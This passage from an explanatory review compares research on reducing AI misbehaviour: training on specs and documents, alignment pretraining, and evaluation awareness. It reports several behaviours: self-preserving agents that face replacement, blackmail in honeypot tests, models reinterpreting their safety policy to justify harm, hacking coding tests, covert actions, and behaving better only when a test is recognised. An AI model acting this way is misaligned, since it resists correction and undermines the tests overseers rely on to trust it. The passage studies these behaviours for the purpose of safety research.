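The safety experiment used a spec about self-preservation. The spec explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means, and it draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence. Two models were fine-tuned on short conversations without tools, then tested as email agents that learn they may be replaced. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agents misbehaved.

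| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with written reasoning about the spec, no documents | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

These are averages over four training runs. Models trained first on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also did better than models trained only on conversations with written reasoning. This could help developers who monitor a model's reasoning and would rather not train it directly.

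The documents cut the number of conversations needed to reach a given level of safety by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5-32B and 10 to 60 for Qwen3-32B. These factors don't count the 41 million tokens of documents. With up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour even without documents. Li and colleagues think this suggests that the documents' advantage might disappear under heavy training in reasoning, though a harder test might still show a difference.

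The spec discusses the same temptation that appears in the test. The results show transfer from short conversations to a long task with tools, but they don't show whether documents about self-preservation would make an agent more careful with, for instance, a customer's money.

### Reasons compared with more detailed rules

Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test of whether reasons matter. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many narrower ones until it was as long as the second. All three specs had the same number of tokens of training data.

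Both longer specs led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules. They differed most clearly in how often models reinterpreted their own safety policy to justify a harmful action. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 6%. Detailed rules reduced these rates to 12% and 2%, and explained values reduced them to 2% and 0%.

The two specs are equally long, so extra text can't explain why the spec with explained values did better. But detailed rules also helped, so part of the apparent benefit of reasons may come from describing the wanted behaviour more fully. The comparison covers one kind of failure in two models, and a company procedure with no moral reason behind it might gain more from detail.

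### Documents about other AIs

Ordinary pretraining data also contains a lot of text about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects models' behaviour. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

Their test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action, where the bad one would help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down. Of these questions, 2,671 drew on articles and similar sources, and for these the researchers generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The documents, which included news reports, lectures and science fiction, explained why the AI chose one action over the other. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks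 and had no matching documents. The table shows the percentage of the time each base model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

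Adding the good examples worked better than removing the bad ones, and it also affected answers to questions that no document had covered. AI models working from safety literature wrote both the covered and uncovered questions in the same format, so the uncovered ones test new situations but not a new kind of behaviour.

All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, including some safety data. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents late worked almost as well as adding them early. Models that saw them throughout pretraining and midtraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw about a tenth as many at the very end of base training.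 The documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points and did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

Tice and colleagues list their study's main limits. Their models are too weak to be tested realistically as agents, they had the resources for only one pretraining run of each kind, and the later training included no reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's negative result

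In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the method on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one version of the pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a baseline on neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

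The versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but they all scored high and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold on seven chat evaluations. Both versions with documents did at least as well as the baseline on all seven, and they scored about the same as each other on five. On the other two, the version with good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, while the version with bad examples did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in health, law and other domains. In tests as agents, which covered covert rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly.

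The benefit from documents about misbehaviour suggests that a document's subject may matter more than the example it sets. OpenAI's researchers hypothesise that training on text about alignment failures makes those failures more salient to the model, which can then learn good behaviour faster in later training. Tice and colleagues had seen a hint of this when, after fine-tuning, their model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose bad actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

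### Which differences might explain the conflict

| Study | Documents | Model | Later training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing well or badly; 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when added late | 6.9 billion parameters | Chat, including safety data | Questions with two options |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens from the same collection | About the size of o4-mini | Mathematics, code and reasoning, no safety data | The same questions, chat and agents |
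| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens about a spec and its reasons | 32 billion parameters | Conversations that follow the spec | Agents tempted to protect themselves |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Over 300 million tokens about a constitution, with stories | Small and mid-sized Claude models | General chat; in some runs also training for harmlessness | Blackmail and other honeypots |

The studies agree where their tests overlap, so their results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI used a version of the blackmail scenario on which Anthropic's tests are also based, and training on documents about well-behaved AIs helped in that scenario. The negative findings concern other behaviour, such as hacking a coding test, which neither of the Anthropic studies measured after document training.

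The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, since Li and colleagues used far less than OpenAI. The content is a more likely one, but it can't be the whole explanation. A spec describes how this particular model should behave and why, while Tice and colleagues' documents are about other AIs. However, those documents also give reasons for the AI's choice, and Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour with only 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that was not presented as Claude.

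Later training may matter more. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents and conversations together had much more effect than either alone, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety conversations. If documents mainly influence how a model interprets later demonstrations, they should do little without those demonstrations. However, the constitution documents reduced blackmail even when followed only by general chat training, and blackmail was also the one chat evaluation in which OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AIs did clearly better than those about badly behaved ones.

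Reinforcement learning on reasoning could also have overwritten the effect. In OpenAI's chat evaluations, scores for all versions rose during that training in every test except the blackmail scenario, by more than any difference between documents. None of the positive results comes from a model that had comparable training afterwards. A researcher could separate these explanations by training copies of one base model on each collection of documents, following each with reasoning training, with or without added safety conversations, and testing all four versions the same way.

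### When training reaches the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a test can overstate a model's safety when the model was trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic trained only two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the artificial honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in testing fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

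If a model has not been trained on scenarios like those in a honeypot evaluation, a good score is evidence that it will also behave well in other tempting situations. After such training, the score may reflect only what the model learned from similar scenarios. The developer has then lost a way to detect the wider problem, which may remain unfixed. Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as one jailbreak, because passing the test then nearly amounts to fixing the fault.

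The studies differ in how closely their training data resembles their tests. Tice and colleagues' matching documents are nearly as close to their questions as the artificial honeypots are to the blackmail test, so the textbook questions are better evidence of transfer. Li and colleagues' spec and the advice data share the test's theme but not its form. OpenAI's trait training was less similar to its evaluations, most of which had no training examples built around them.

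### When models recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for reasons that don't apply in ordinary use, even if the test scenarios were kept out of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced alignment evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3.

A comparison with a control model removes the problem only if both models recognise the test equally often, and training can change how often a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, o3 wrote that it might be in a test in 2.3% of runs before the training that reduced its covert actions, and in 4.5% after. Even if all the extra runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for only 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell. But a model can recognise a test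 without writing that it has, and nobody knows how often o3 did so.

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test, even when it doesn't say so in writing. A system card quoted by a commenter in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* describes an audit in which Anthropic suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. The audited model then misbehaved moderately more often, at a higher rate than Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but a lower one than Sonnet 4.5. (Anthropic had not suppressed the signal in those three models, so the comparison is unfair to the audited one.) Evidently, only part of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

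The problem has grown in newer models. Anthropic had investigators examine the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model believed it was being tested and that this belief shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit results for evaluation awareness.

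A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the difference holds up, a developer who tested both models only with the line would greatly overestimate how much safer the newer one is without it.

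Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in long agent tasks where they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the test measured raised scores and a false one lowered them. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. For example, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning it would otherwise have heeded.

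Safety training can therefore also appear not to transfer when the model has learned the behaviour but misjudged what the test required.

One response is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method, which removes identifying details from recent conversations, cuts each one off at some point, and has a new model write the next response. According to OpenAI, a realistic context seems to reduce test awareness considerably. But replayed conversations can reveal only problems that are reasonably common in current use, whereas a honeypot can present a decision that no user has yet put to a model.

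New kinds of use can lead to failures that neither approach covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests from those incidents, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring access.

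OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats fixed tests as only one source of evidence. The company also monitors models during training and in use, and has auditors search for failures. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* outlined a planned six-week outside review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
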